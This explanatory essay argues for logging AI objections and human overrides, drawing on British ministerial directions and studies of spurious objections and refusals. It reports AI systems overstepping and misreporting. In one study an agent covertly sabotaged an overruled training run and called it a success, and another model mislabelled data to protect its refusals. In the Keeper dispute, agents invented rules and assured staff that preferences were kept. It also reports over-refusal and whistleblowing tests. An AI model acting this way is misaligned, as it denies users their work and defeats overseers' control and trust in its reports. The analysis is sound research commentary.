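# Spurious AI objections and the value of objection records

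## What a record of AI objections is for

An AI objection record is a lasting log of an AI model's objections to its instructions and what a person decided about each one. An objection is a reason the model states against carrying out an instruction. The person may agree and change the instruction, or may override the objection by going ahead anyway. The record's reviewers are either supervisors, who look at entries before a decision takes effect, or investigators, who work out afterwards who knew what.

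In a hypothetical case, a company that manages apartment buildings uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to schedule maintenance. In October a manager tells the agent to postpone nine boiler inspections until January because the inspection budget has run out. The agent replies that, according to last year's inspection notes, two of the boilers gave high carbon monoxide readings and the engineer asked for a recheck by the end of November. It recommends keeping those two appointments and moving the other seven. The manager answers that there is no money for any of them before January and tells it to go ahead. The agent postpones all nine, and the system saves an entry with the instruction, the objection, the notes supporting it, the manager's name, her reason and the time.

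In December, carbon monoxide from one of those two boilers puts a tenant in hospital, and an inquiry opens. Without the entry, the manager can say that she moved nine routine appointments and that nobody told her two of them weren't routine. The inquiry may have no way of showing otherwise. If the entry exists, she has to explain why she put the budget ahead of a specific safety warning. She may have a good answer. Perhaps she asked her director for emergency money and the director refused, in which case the inquiry moves on to the director. Either way, the entry settles what she had been told when she made the decision. It doesn't settle whether she is to blame for overriding the warning, which is a separate and harder question.

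Objections are easy to confuse with refusals. A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of a task, with or without giving a reason. The boiler agent objected and then complied. It could have objected and refused, leaving the manager to move the appointments herself. It could also have refused by saying only that it was unable to help, but then the inquiry would have had no claim about the boilers to check.

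The record is cleaner when a model objects and then complies than when it refuses, because one entry contains both the warning and the decision to proceed. After a refusal, a determined manager might reword the request, switch to another model or do the job by hand, and the log shows an override only if it also records that later step.

### The British ministerial direction

Government has a working version of this arrangement, with human officials in the model's place. The permanent secretary, the most senior official in a British government department, is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for this role, sets four tests that a spending proposal has to pass:

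- Regularity: the spending has a legal basis, authority from Parliament and the Treasury, and room in the agreed budget.
- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations.
- Value for money: it serves the policy's aims at good value for the public purse as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time with the resources it has.

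If a proposal fails any of these tests, the official first looks for a change that would make it pass. If there is none and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and specify which test the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the order, the official has to follow it "without further ado". The official also sends the papers to the Treasury, the head of the National Audit Office, the department's select committee and the Public Accounts Committee (the members of Parliament who examine government spending). The government then publishes both letters on its website, unless the public interest requires secrecy.

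A ministerial direction makes the minister, not the official, accountable for whether the money achieves its purpose, according to Durrant's *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* (2021), published by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Under the Treasury's rules, a direction cannot authorize anything unlawful or make improper spending proper. The official does not have to change their mind. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) says that the official's judgment on the four tests stands after the direction, and that the official must keep working to bring the spending back into line.

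A recent request shows how narrow such an objection can be. In February 2026 the Prime Minister wanted to approve a severance package for Sir Chris Wormald, who was leaving the post of Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. In *Letter from Cat Little CB Civil Service Chief Operating Officer Cabinet Office*, Little (2026) told him that the payment met the tests of regularity and feasibility. It failed on propriety because Little had a conflict of interest, since a Cabinet Secretary has a role in managing permanent secretaries such as Little. Little could not reach a conclusion on value for money in the time available. Little asked for a direction on those two grounds and promised to proceed at once if the Prime Minister gave one. The Cabinet Office (2026) published the request and his reply on the day of the letter.

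That letter does not call the payment a mistake, and an official can request a direction even for a decision he supports. According to *British Steel* (Markson, 2025), Gareth Davies, permanent secretary at the Department for Business and Trade, agreed with the decision to take control of the company's blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, but asked for a direction in April 2025 because he could not vouch for its value for money or feasibility. A good objection can be this modest, identifying the standard in doubt and leaving the decision to the person entitled to make it.

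Directions carry weight partly because they are rare. A Treasury answer in Hansard (2000), the official report of Parliament, counts 26 from 1990 to July 2000, with no more than five in any year and none in two of the years. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) reports seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Public figures for later years are less complete. A Treasury answer of November 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers*, counts no published directions since 6 July of that year. That count excludes any confidential directions. When a member of Parliament asked whether ministers had issued any of those since July 2024, the Treasury replied, in an answer on Parallel Parliament (2026), that it does not publish that information.

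The jump in directions in 2020 is Whitehall's closest thing to a test of how volume affects a record of this kind. Fourteen of that year's 19 directions concerned the pandemic, and Durrant thinks many of them were unavoidable, since departments had to get money out before anyone could be sure it was well spent. But Durrant worried that, with so many at once, each direction risked "getting lost in the noise" and receiving less scrutiny from Parliament and the press. This is an informed observer's warning, not a measurement of how much scrutiny fell. Still, as few as 19 directions in a year were enough to prompt it, even though nobody has shown that the officials' objections were unsound.

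Northern Ireland's ministers had issued two or three directions in a typical year when its Assembly was sitting, but the Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 69 between January 2020 and October 2022, against 26 in England and none in Scotland or Wales. Officials cited value for money as a ground 56 times. Five of the 69 directions concerned one business grant scheme and its extensions, and ministers issued seven on 29 March 2021, just before the end of the financial year. The Assembly's Public Accounts Committee had not identified an inappropriate direction by the end of its term in 2022, but the auditors still thought the frequency needed explaining. They believed that officials should rarely request directions, and that a request could show either an official's strength in upholding the rules or a risk-averse attempt to pass a doubtful decision up to the minister. The more often officials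 ask, the harder it is for an outsider to tell which of these explains a given request.

### What exists for AI

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, leaves room for both refusals and objections. It asks Claude to give human oversight priority over its own ethical judgment for now, but distinguishes this from "blind obedience". It rules out undermining people with proper authority who act as a check on the model, for example by telling it to stop. Within that limit, the January 2026 version lets Claude act as a conscientious objector, which means it can decline work it judges seriously wrong as long as it does not resist oversight. This is a refusal in the terms used above. The constitution also commits Anthropic to developing ways for Claude to flag disagreement, which is an objection. It discourages needless caution too, such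 as hedging so much that Claude refuses whenever it is in doubt.

A commitment to develop a channel leaves open most of what the British rules settle, such as who has to answer an objection and who receives a copy. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller scheme for companies that build or use advanced AI. Every consequential decision would have a record, written before anyone acts on it, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary.

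Rosenbacke and colleagues have human challengers in mind, ideally people whose pay does not depend on the decision going through, so applying their scheme to objections from a model extends it beyond what they proposed. They say a record provides answerability, meaning that a named person has to explain the decision, but accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. Much of the argument about AI objection records concerns a proposed practice, so evidence about how it would work has to come partly from neighboring fields.

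The British analogy also has a weak point. A permanent secretary who approves bad spending has to defend it in front of a committee, and a direction moves that accountability to the minister by rule, even if the official was being overcautious. The boiler agent had no such accountability to hand over. The manager was already responsible for the boilers, and the entry only adds proof that she was warned. The AI record is therefore more fragile than the British one, because no such rule backs an entry and its force depends on whether a sensible person should have taken the warning seriously.

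### Four outcomes

Whether a warning deserved to be taken seriously depends on the information available to the model at the time. By that standard, each task a model handles has one of four outcomes.

| | The task warranted an objection | The task was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **The model objects** | Valid objection | Spurious objection |
| **The model does not object** | Missed problem | Correct silence |

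The agent's warning about the two boilers was a valid objection. If it had moved all nine appointments without comment despite having the engineer's notes, that would have been a missed problem. Postponing the repainting of a stairwell without comment is correct silence, and objecting that the delay might endanger residents is a spurious objection.

Later events do not change the label. The objection would still have been valid if the tenant had never fallen ill, because the readings were high and the recheck was due. If the engineer's notes had never reached the system, the agent's silence would have been correct even though the tenant went to hospital. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviews to judge human decisions the same way, by what people disclosed and answered at the time rather than by the outcome.

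An objection record covers only the top row of the table, the cases where the AI objected. Missed problems and correct silences both go unrecorded, so a reviewer with only the log cannot tell them apart. The UK government's records have the same limitation. Its collection, *Ministerial Directions*, notes that there were no published directions between 2011 and 2014. Ministers may have proposed nothing doubtful in those years, or officials may have failed to ask for directions when they should have.

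In the top row, valid and spurious objections can look alike. Suppose the boiler agent had raised 200 other objections that autumn, to repainted stairwells and late light bulbs, nearly all of them groundless. The manager tells the inquiry that she had stopped reading them by October, as anyone would have. The entry about the two boilers is worded exactly as before and still has her name on it, but the inquiry now has some reason to believe her. How many spurious entries can a record hold before it can no longer be used to hold the person who went ahead responsible?

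## Which objections are spurious, and why models make them

The inquiry needs a rule for deciding which of the boiler agent's 200 other objections were groundless. An objection is spurious if nothing the model could have known at the time warranted it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the model could have known and whether that warranted an objection.

What a model could have known includes information it could easily have looked up, as well as the text of its instruction. Suppose the agent objects that moving an elevator inspection will leave the elevator without a valid certificate, when last week's certificate is in a folder the agent can open. That objection is spurious because the agent could have checked in a few seconds. If the certificate exists only on an insurer's system that the agent cannot reach, the same objection is valid, although mistaken. An agent that knows it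 sees only part of the paperwork would do better to ask whether anyone has inspected the elevator recently.

The facts warrant an objection only if the harm is likely enough and bad enough that a competent person in the same job would have thought it worth the manager's time. Reasonable people will disagree about which harms meet that standard.

An objection can be worth making even if the harm it warns of never happens. An outcome test, which counts an objection as good if the harm came about and spurious if it didn't, is easier to apply than a judgment of the objection itself, because nobody has to reconstruct what the model had in front of it and a computer could do most of the scoring. But it misjudges warnings about serious harms that are individually unlikely. Suppose a boiler with readings like those in the engineer's notes has a one-in-twenty chance of making somebody ill before January.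 If managers override twenty such warnings, about nineteen will count as spurious. Each was still worth making, because a 5% chance of poisoning a tenant justifies an inspection.

The outcome test also gives the wrong result when people act on a warning. If the manager had kept the two appointments and the engineer had repaired the boilers, nobody would have gone to hospital, so the warning would have counted against the agent even though it had prevented the harm.

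Outcomes are still useful as evidence across many cases. Suppose the agent gave 500 separate warnings, each putting the risk of harm at one in twenty, and managers overrode all of them, but nobody came to harm. If the agent's estimates were right, about 25 of those cases should have ended badly, so it was almost certainly overestimating the danger. A reviewer can check a model's judgment this way without labeling any one entry by its outcome.

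### Hard cases

Even a valid objection can make a reader less patient with later ones. If the engineer's carbon monoxide meter had been faulty and both boilers fine, the agent's objection would still have been valid, because it was sound given the notes the agent had. A manager who overrode it would have been right only by luck. But she might remember the objection as a fuss about nothing, and she would probably read the next warning with that in mind.

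Now suppose the agent objects to postponing the stairwell repainting because the company promised tenants in its spring newsletter that the work would be finished by October. The company did make that promise, and it breaks it when the paint goes on late, as the agent predicted. The outcome test therefore scores the objection as a success. But the objection was spurious given what the agent knew, because no sensible manager would change the schedule over it. The point belonged in a progress note, if anywhere. The outcome test would thus reject most of the boiler warnings and keep the objection about the newsletter.

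Disagreements about values are harder to judge. If a landlord tells the agent to raise every rent to the legal maximum, and the agent objects that this is unfair to elderly long-term tenants, no later event will show who was right. A reviewer can still check, for example, whether the agent had its facts straight, whether it presented a moral opinion as a legal rule, and whether the landlord had already considered the point and decided. Some objections that look like value disagreements fail these checks. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) includes a complaint from Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio. He said that Claude treated a four-day-old, non-binding draft consultation paper as law, and broke ad tracking for 60% of his test players as a result. A model that can read the paper can see that it is a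 draft, whatever one thinks of ad tracking.

A real dispute about values may remain after those checks. Labeling it valid or spurious would only record the labeler's opinion, so it seems better to count such entries separately as contested. The same problem affects published tests, where the developer usually decides which requests a model should accept. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's own results for its November 2026 model. He noticed some slippage on the safeguards measures and suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong.

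Safety researchers also provoke objections on purpose, by inventing a company and planting evidence of a crime in its files. If a planted memo describes faked drug-trial data and the model has no way of knowing that the memo is fiction, its objection is as valid as it would be in a real company. The outcome test wrongly counts every such objection as a false alarm because there is no victim. The case is less clear when the model suspects a test, but it can rarely be sure, and if the suspicion is correct, stating a concern to the user does little harm, and much less than drastic action would.

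The tester can also prompt the model to object. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, simulates a workplace for another and observes its behavior. The developers found that their auditor sometimes nudged the other model with questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" An objection that follows such a question may be reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would object on its own.

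### Refusing too much and worrying too much

A model can react wrongly to an acceptable request in two main ways. It can over-refuse, which means declining work it should have done, such as postponing the stairwell repainting. It can also show misplaced concern, which means doing the work but raising an alarm out of proportion to the risk, such as postponing the repainting but warning that this endangers tenants.

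People notice over-refusal quickly because the work stops. They complain, switch to another product or post a screenshot, and the developer hears about it. They protest less about misplaced concern because they can scroll past it in a few seconds. Misplaced concern is also more likely to fill an objection record, since a bare refusal may leave no reason to log.

Not every partial refusal is a fault. In a test described in its September 2026 system card, a developer's published report on testing a new model, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model engaged with the scene but left out the words of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. One may disagree with that decision, but the model identified the specific element it objected to and gave a reason that a reviewer could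 assess.

Developers measure refusals far more systematically than misplaced concern. Most of the available figures count whether a model helped, so a model that helps but adds three paragraphs of needless warnings would ordinarily pass. Anthropic discusses what seems to be a closely related problem, which it calls "wet blanket" responses, in its June 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5.

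### How often current models refuse acceptable work

The September system card includes a test that resembles everyday agent work. Anthropic gave its models the standard tools of Claude Code, its coding agent, and 122 requests about computer security. Half broke the company's usage policy, for example by asking for malware. The other 61 were sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analyzing the results of an authorized break-in test. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards it may add in its products. The last column below converts the success rates into runs.

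| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with permitted requests | Permitted runs without help, out of 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | about 2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | about 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | about 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | about 19 |

These rates are low for requests that Anthropic chose because they were sensitive, and a model scheduling maintenance or drafting invoices should fail even less often. But the test is small, and Mythos 5.1's ten or so failures could come from one request that it declined on every attempt or from ten requests that it declined once each. The difference matters to someone relying on the model, because rewording the request might avoid the first kind of failure, while the second would occur at random.

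Needless refusal rates are lower in other sensitive areas. On Anthropic's election tests, Mythos 5.1 refused none of the harmless single-message requests. An online summary of an earlier system card, *Section 8*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview needlessly refused 0.04% of harmless requests touching on child safety, compared with 0.67% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models and decided what counted as harmless, so the results may not carry over to other developers' models.

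Users of the finished product can have a very different experience, because developers often put a classifier, a separate program that flags risky requests, in front of the model. Anthropic's may send flagged requests to an older model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, the publicly available model Anthropic released in June 2026. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw the system fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

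Anthropic has since narrowed these filters. In early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right, and people were making much the same requests, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.

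Companies should not record a classifier's block as an objection by the model. The model may never have considered the request, and it gave no reason for declining it. A company that logs blocks and objections together could end up with thousands of entries that contain no objection to override.

### Why models object without good reason

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of a single word or phrase. According to Noqta (2026), a technology site, Claude Fable 5 refused to edit some people's résumés because their job titles, such as "Application Security Architect", contained security terms. This could happen because a system learns from examples in which words about attacks and exploits often accompany dangerous requests, and then gives those words weight in harmless requests too. Such a refusal is spurious even when judged only by what the system could have known, since the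 rest of the résumé makes the purpose plain.

Training can also make a model too cautious even when it interprets the request correctly. Suppose a model loses 49 points for helping with something harmful and one point for refusing something harmless. If it estimates the chance of harm as *p*, it loses an average of 49*p* points by helping and 1 − *p* by refusing. These are equal when *p* is 1 in 50, so the model scores best by refusing every request riskier than that. At that threshold, 49 out of every 50 refusals will stop harmless work.

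The figure of 49 is invented, but a lopsided penalty can be justified. If a request might lead to a nerve agent, wrongly helping does far more harm than wrongly refusing, so refusing at a 2% risk is warranted. Spurious refusals and objections appear when the model applies the same caution to work where the worst possible outcome is a late paint job. Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to make the penalty steeper than the harm justifies.

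Some of the evidence fits this account. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. When Anthropic tightened its filters for Fable 5, it warned in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives, or harmless requests flagged by mistake. In the September test, though, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, while Sonnet 5 failed to help with permitted ones about three times as often. There were too few failures to rely heavily on this comparison, but it suggests that a model that is better at telling malicious requests from permitted ones can avoid needless refusals without complying with more harmful requests.

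The model often can't see the information that would settle the matter. A security consultant who asks an agent to scan a client's network may have a signed contract that the agent hasn't been shown. A payment that looks like a bribe in one email may have an ordinary explanation that someone gave over the phone. Objections based on this kind of ignorance can be valid by the test above and still be a nuisance. They are spurious when the model could have checked but didn't, or when it states a guess as a finding.

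The model may also react to the kind of story it seems to be in, a possibility Anthropic tried to test. For example, a secretive memo and a nervous executive suggest a scandal, whatever the memo is about.

### The Petri experiment on whistleblowing

In the study Anthropic published with Petri in October 2025, the auditor model placed other models inside fictional organizations as autonomous agents. Each agent had a routine job, such as summarizing documents for the next day's meeting, and came across signs deep in a large set of notes and emails that the organization was doing something wrong. The researchers gave the agent goals like protecting patients' wellbeing or shareholders' interests, and the tools to act on them, but avoided instructions that might push it toward reporting, such as telling it to act boldly. Another model read the transcript and scored how far the agent had gone toward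 whistleblowing, meaning disclosing the apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative, and the study counted only scores of 9 or 10 out of 10.

After reading transcripts from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers picked out four features that might be driving the behavior and removed them one at a time:

- Agency: the model had a goal and the freedom to pursue it, instead of acting as an assistant who reports to someone.
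- Leadership complicity: senior people knew about the wrongdoing or took part in it.
- Narrative cues: the files contained ominous lines, such as one about keeping the matter from the US Food and Drug Administration.
- Actual wrongdoing: the organization was doing something harmful.

Anthropic charted the results for seven models on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original scenarios, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at about 0.8, followed by Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at roughly 0.75 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored lowest at about 0.25. Taking away agency usually had the largest effect, lowering GPT-5's score to below 0.05. Models in an assistant's role typically gave the information to the user and took no further action, which is much closer to an objection than to whistleblowing. When the leadership seemed uninvolved, models tended to raise the matter inside the organization before going to anyone outside.

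Removing the actual wrongdoing lowered the scores too, but not to zero. In one scenario, the company was releasing clean water into the ocean. The water was safe according to the documents, but staff wrote messages about keeping the practice quiet because it might look bad. Some models still tried to report it, as they did in a case about putting sugar in candy.

Anthropic took this as support for the idea that models respond partly to the structure of the story. The evidence is mixed. Removing the ominous lines made a measurable difference only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, whereas one would expect a broader effect if every model were following a script about corporate villains. But the clean-water scenario removed only the harm and kept the secrecy, so models still had much of the story to react to.

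The secrecy also makes it harder to judge the models. A new employee who found messages about keeping a discharge of water quiet might reasonably ask a colleague why. A model that asked the user the same question would arguably be raising a valid concern. Reporting the company to a regulator would be far out of proportion when, according to the file, the water is clean. Whether a reaction is spurious therefore depends on both what triggered it and how far the model takes it.

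The study has other limits. Anthropic called the results preliminary, and many Petri transcripts contain clues that they are not real, such as messages with dates older than the model's training data. The models are now more than a year old. The scores also come from scenarios built to tempt the models, so a score of 0.8 is not the chance that an agent in an ordinary office will call the authorities. The harmless cases do show that a capable model could be given information that cleared the people it suspected and still act on its suspicion.

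### Acting on a concern without stating it

In a related study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test what newer models do after a person has heard their objection and overruled it. In the scenario, an agent at a fictional AI company has objected to a training run meant to remove another model's capacity for a kind of introspection. The project lead calls the decision final and restricts the agent's posting rights. The run is due to start that night.

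Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one trial it replaced the files the training run needed with zeros, let the run finish, and posted a summary calling it a success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. The other 11 models acted covertly once in 220 trials, though all of them sometimes stepped in without permission and told the team. The researchers had searched for a situation that would produce this behavior, partly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, so the counts can't be used to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of its 20 trials that it might be in a test.

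A model's concern can go unstated and show up only as a wrong label. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed its operator's instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt stated that this label would help train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the "compliant" label was the one that would be used to train out refusals, the figure fell to 16.7%. Under the original consequence, adding an explicit option to decline reduced it to 4.4%.

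The graders in that experiment had an objection to the task, and some of them stated it in their private reasoning. Anyone using the labels would have seen only a wrong answer in the usual format. The objection may have been reasonable, but nobody could weigh it, answer it or take responsibility for overriding it, because it never reached a person as an objection.

### The Keeper dispute

In November 2026 a real company, the matchmaking service Keeper, accused Claude of something similar. Keeper uses AI to predict whom its members will find attractive. Its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon model to search the company's code for sabotage by Anthropic's models. On November 27 he said on X that Claude had silently added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences and had deliberately damaged a model that estimates IQ. He then posted a timeline, summarized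 by Neon, that one of his engineers had pulled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code's history.

Freedom Bunker gives the fullest account of that timeline. On October 15 an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members list, including skin tone. Five days later Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep all of them unless one hurt the system's accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within an hour, one of Claude's helper agents called ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Half an hour later, another helper set aside skin tone too.

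On October 22 Claude shortened a Slack update for the company's leadership, keeping the exclusion of ethnicity but dropping the mention of skin tone. Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later a review agent recommended leaving the matter to a human, but the agent repairing the code removed the preferences. Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". On November 19 Claude drafted a message assuring the machine-learning lead that the system included all the preferences. In a note written 11 minutes afterwards, it recorded that about a seventh of the members it had sampled were left without any preferences about looks that the system could use. The next day a different agent on a new task repeated that skin tone was protected.

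Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes as well. Kozloski considered this an ideological rule that one agent invented, another passed off as a bug fix, and a third hid from management.

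Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied on X that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He attributed such reports to what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that Arbus said the company had seen similar behavior in several models, including Opus 5.5, which is listed as co-author of Keeper's change. He said users could ask Claude to review and remove its own rules, and that Anthropic was working to reduce the problem in future models.

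The word "silently" was disputed too. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer on October 22 that "the fix drops those preferences". A line in the code review summary also mentioned this. Kozloski answered that the company produced about a million lines of code a week, that only a bot had checked every line, and that nobody had asked for the rule. Some critics argued that Keeper's staff had ignored a request for permission in the logs. Kozloski said that the request concerned a different question, and that Claude's stated default was to keep what members had written.

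Anthropic's explanation fits the way the rule spread. A helper's cautious label became code, and a month later another agent treated it as an established fact. The code also discarded preferences about features that Keeper's system didn't track, such as freckles, and ideology doesn't easily explain that. Overcaution is a weaker explanation for the messages assuring people that everything was in place, which could have come from careless summarizing or from one agent not knowing what another had done. The published logs do not establish a motive, and as of Mint's report Kozloski had not released the logs behind his claim about the IQ model.

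The audit also deserves some suspicion, because a model asked to look for sabotage can raise spurious alarms just as easily as a model looking for ethical problems. Kozloski told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question, and other developers who made similar accusations that week had prompted their auditors similarly. One asked Neon to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Al Toukhi's audit found 58 unwanted policies in his game but attributed only about 40 to AI agents, and the rest to colleagues or to defaults that nobody had built.

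People were ready to believe the worst partly because Anthropic had recently hidden safeguards from its users. For the first two days after Fable 5's release in June, Anthropic ran safeguards that could weaken the model's help with some kinds of AI research without telling the person asking. By the company's estimate, they affected about 0.03% of traffic. In an apology reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff, and it made the safeguards visible. If its explanation is right, making interventions visible can lead to more false alarms.

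By Keeper's account, a concern about skin tone existed by October 20. The concern was at least arguable, since people disagree about whether a dating service should sort its members by skin tone. An agent could have raised it with the machine-learning lead in two sentences and had an answer from a named person the same afternoon. Instead, Keeper got a rule in its code and, two days later, a remark that some preferences had been dropped. The remark disclosed a change but contained no argument against the lead's instruction and no request for a decision, so a log of Claude's objections from that week could have been empty.

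Even if Claude had written an entry, the content would have depended on which agent wrote it. According to Keeper's timeline, on October 22 alone, Claude told the engineer that the preferences would stay, the review agent called for a human to decide, and the agent repairing the code deleted the preferences.

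## Objections that change with wording, sampling or copy

A single agent can be as inconsistent as the several agents that worked on Keeper's code. Suppose the manager tells the scheduling agent on Monday to postpone all nine boiler inspections, and it objects. The connection drops before the order takes effect, so she sends the same order again on Tuesday. This time the agent postpones all nine without comment, although the model and the engineer's notes are the same.

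The simplest explanation is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. If the model has a 60% chance of starting a sentence that leads to an objection, the manager gets her warning in about three of every five runs.

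Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully eliminate variation between runs. Providers process many requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch can change how the hardware rounds its sums. Occasionally this changes one token, and the rest of the reply then differs too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts still flipped between runs that used the same prompts and always chose the most likely token.

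### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary between attempts at the same task, while systematic errors recur whenever the same conditions do. Suppose two agents each object to 1% of acceptable tasks. The first objects at random, so any acceptable task, such as a postponed paint job, has a 1% chance of drawing an objection. The second objects whenever an order mentions gas and never otherwise. After 1,000 acceptable tasks, each agent has added about ten spurious entries to the log.

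If the company ran the same 1,000 tasks again, the first agent would object to a mostly different ten and the second to the same ten. The rerun would therefore expose most of the first agent's errors but none of the second's. A reviewer who notices the pattern in the second agent's errors can allow for it, but the first agent's errors have no such pattern.

Whether an error looks systematic or random depends on what stays fixed. An agent that objects to "defer" but not to "postpone" is making a systematic error about a word. But managers don't choose carefully between those words, so the objections will look random to someone reading a year of entries.

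### Larsen's repeated trials

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often refusals vary between tries. The study used 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets and four openly available models that are small by current standards (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered every request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

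Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of its 20 responses that have the most common label. For one request for copyrighted content, a model refused twice, gave partial help 11 times and complied fully 7 times, so the index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen called any request with an index below 0.8 unstable.

| Model | Requests whose label ever changed | Requests with an index below 0.8 | Average index |
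|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 |

One odd response in 20 is enough to put a request in the first column, so the second column is a better guide to serious inconsistency. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how reliable a single response was. It matched the majority label 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature.

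The wavering was concentrated in certain subjects. Requests for copyrighted text had an average index of 0.568, against 0.990 for requests about self-harm, although Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and only 15 fell in the self-harm group. This is a problem for objection records, which add little when a request is obviously harmful, such as one for bomb instructions. They are most useful in doubtful cases, where the verdict seems to be least stable.

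Larger models may behave differently from those in the study. Because every request was harmful, the results don't show how often a model's decision changes on acceptable work. The study also measured refusals, so an agent that objected and then complied might have been counted as giving partial help or as complying.

The labels were inconsistent too. Larsen had two judge models label the responses of two of the four models, and they agreed 89.1% of the time, or 0.62 out of a maximum of 1 after correcting for chance. Llama's share of changing requests was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. For nine requests, one judge gave different labels to identical text. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of changing requests for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The models' responses do vary, but the headline figures probably overstate the variation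 somewhat.

Larger commercial models also refuse inconsistently. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that a model had refused once, but that the test makers had not classed as harmful, and gave each to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. Under a looser rule for responses on which the judges disagreed, the share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%, and Jordan treats the figures as rough orders of magnitude. They cover only prompts that had already been refused once, so the share among all prompts would be much lower.

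### Wording, language and length

Rewording matters only if it changes verdicts more often than repeating the same prompt does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured both rates in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asking four large models who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. Over three identical runs, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the disputes. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about what chance alone would produce. Retelling the same dispute from another point of view altered 24.3%.

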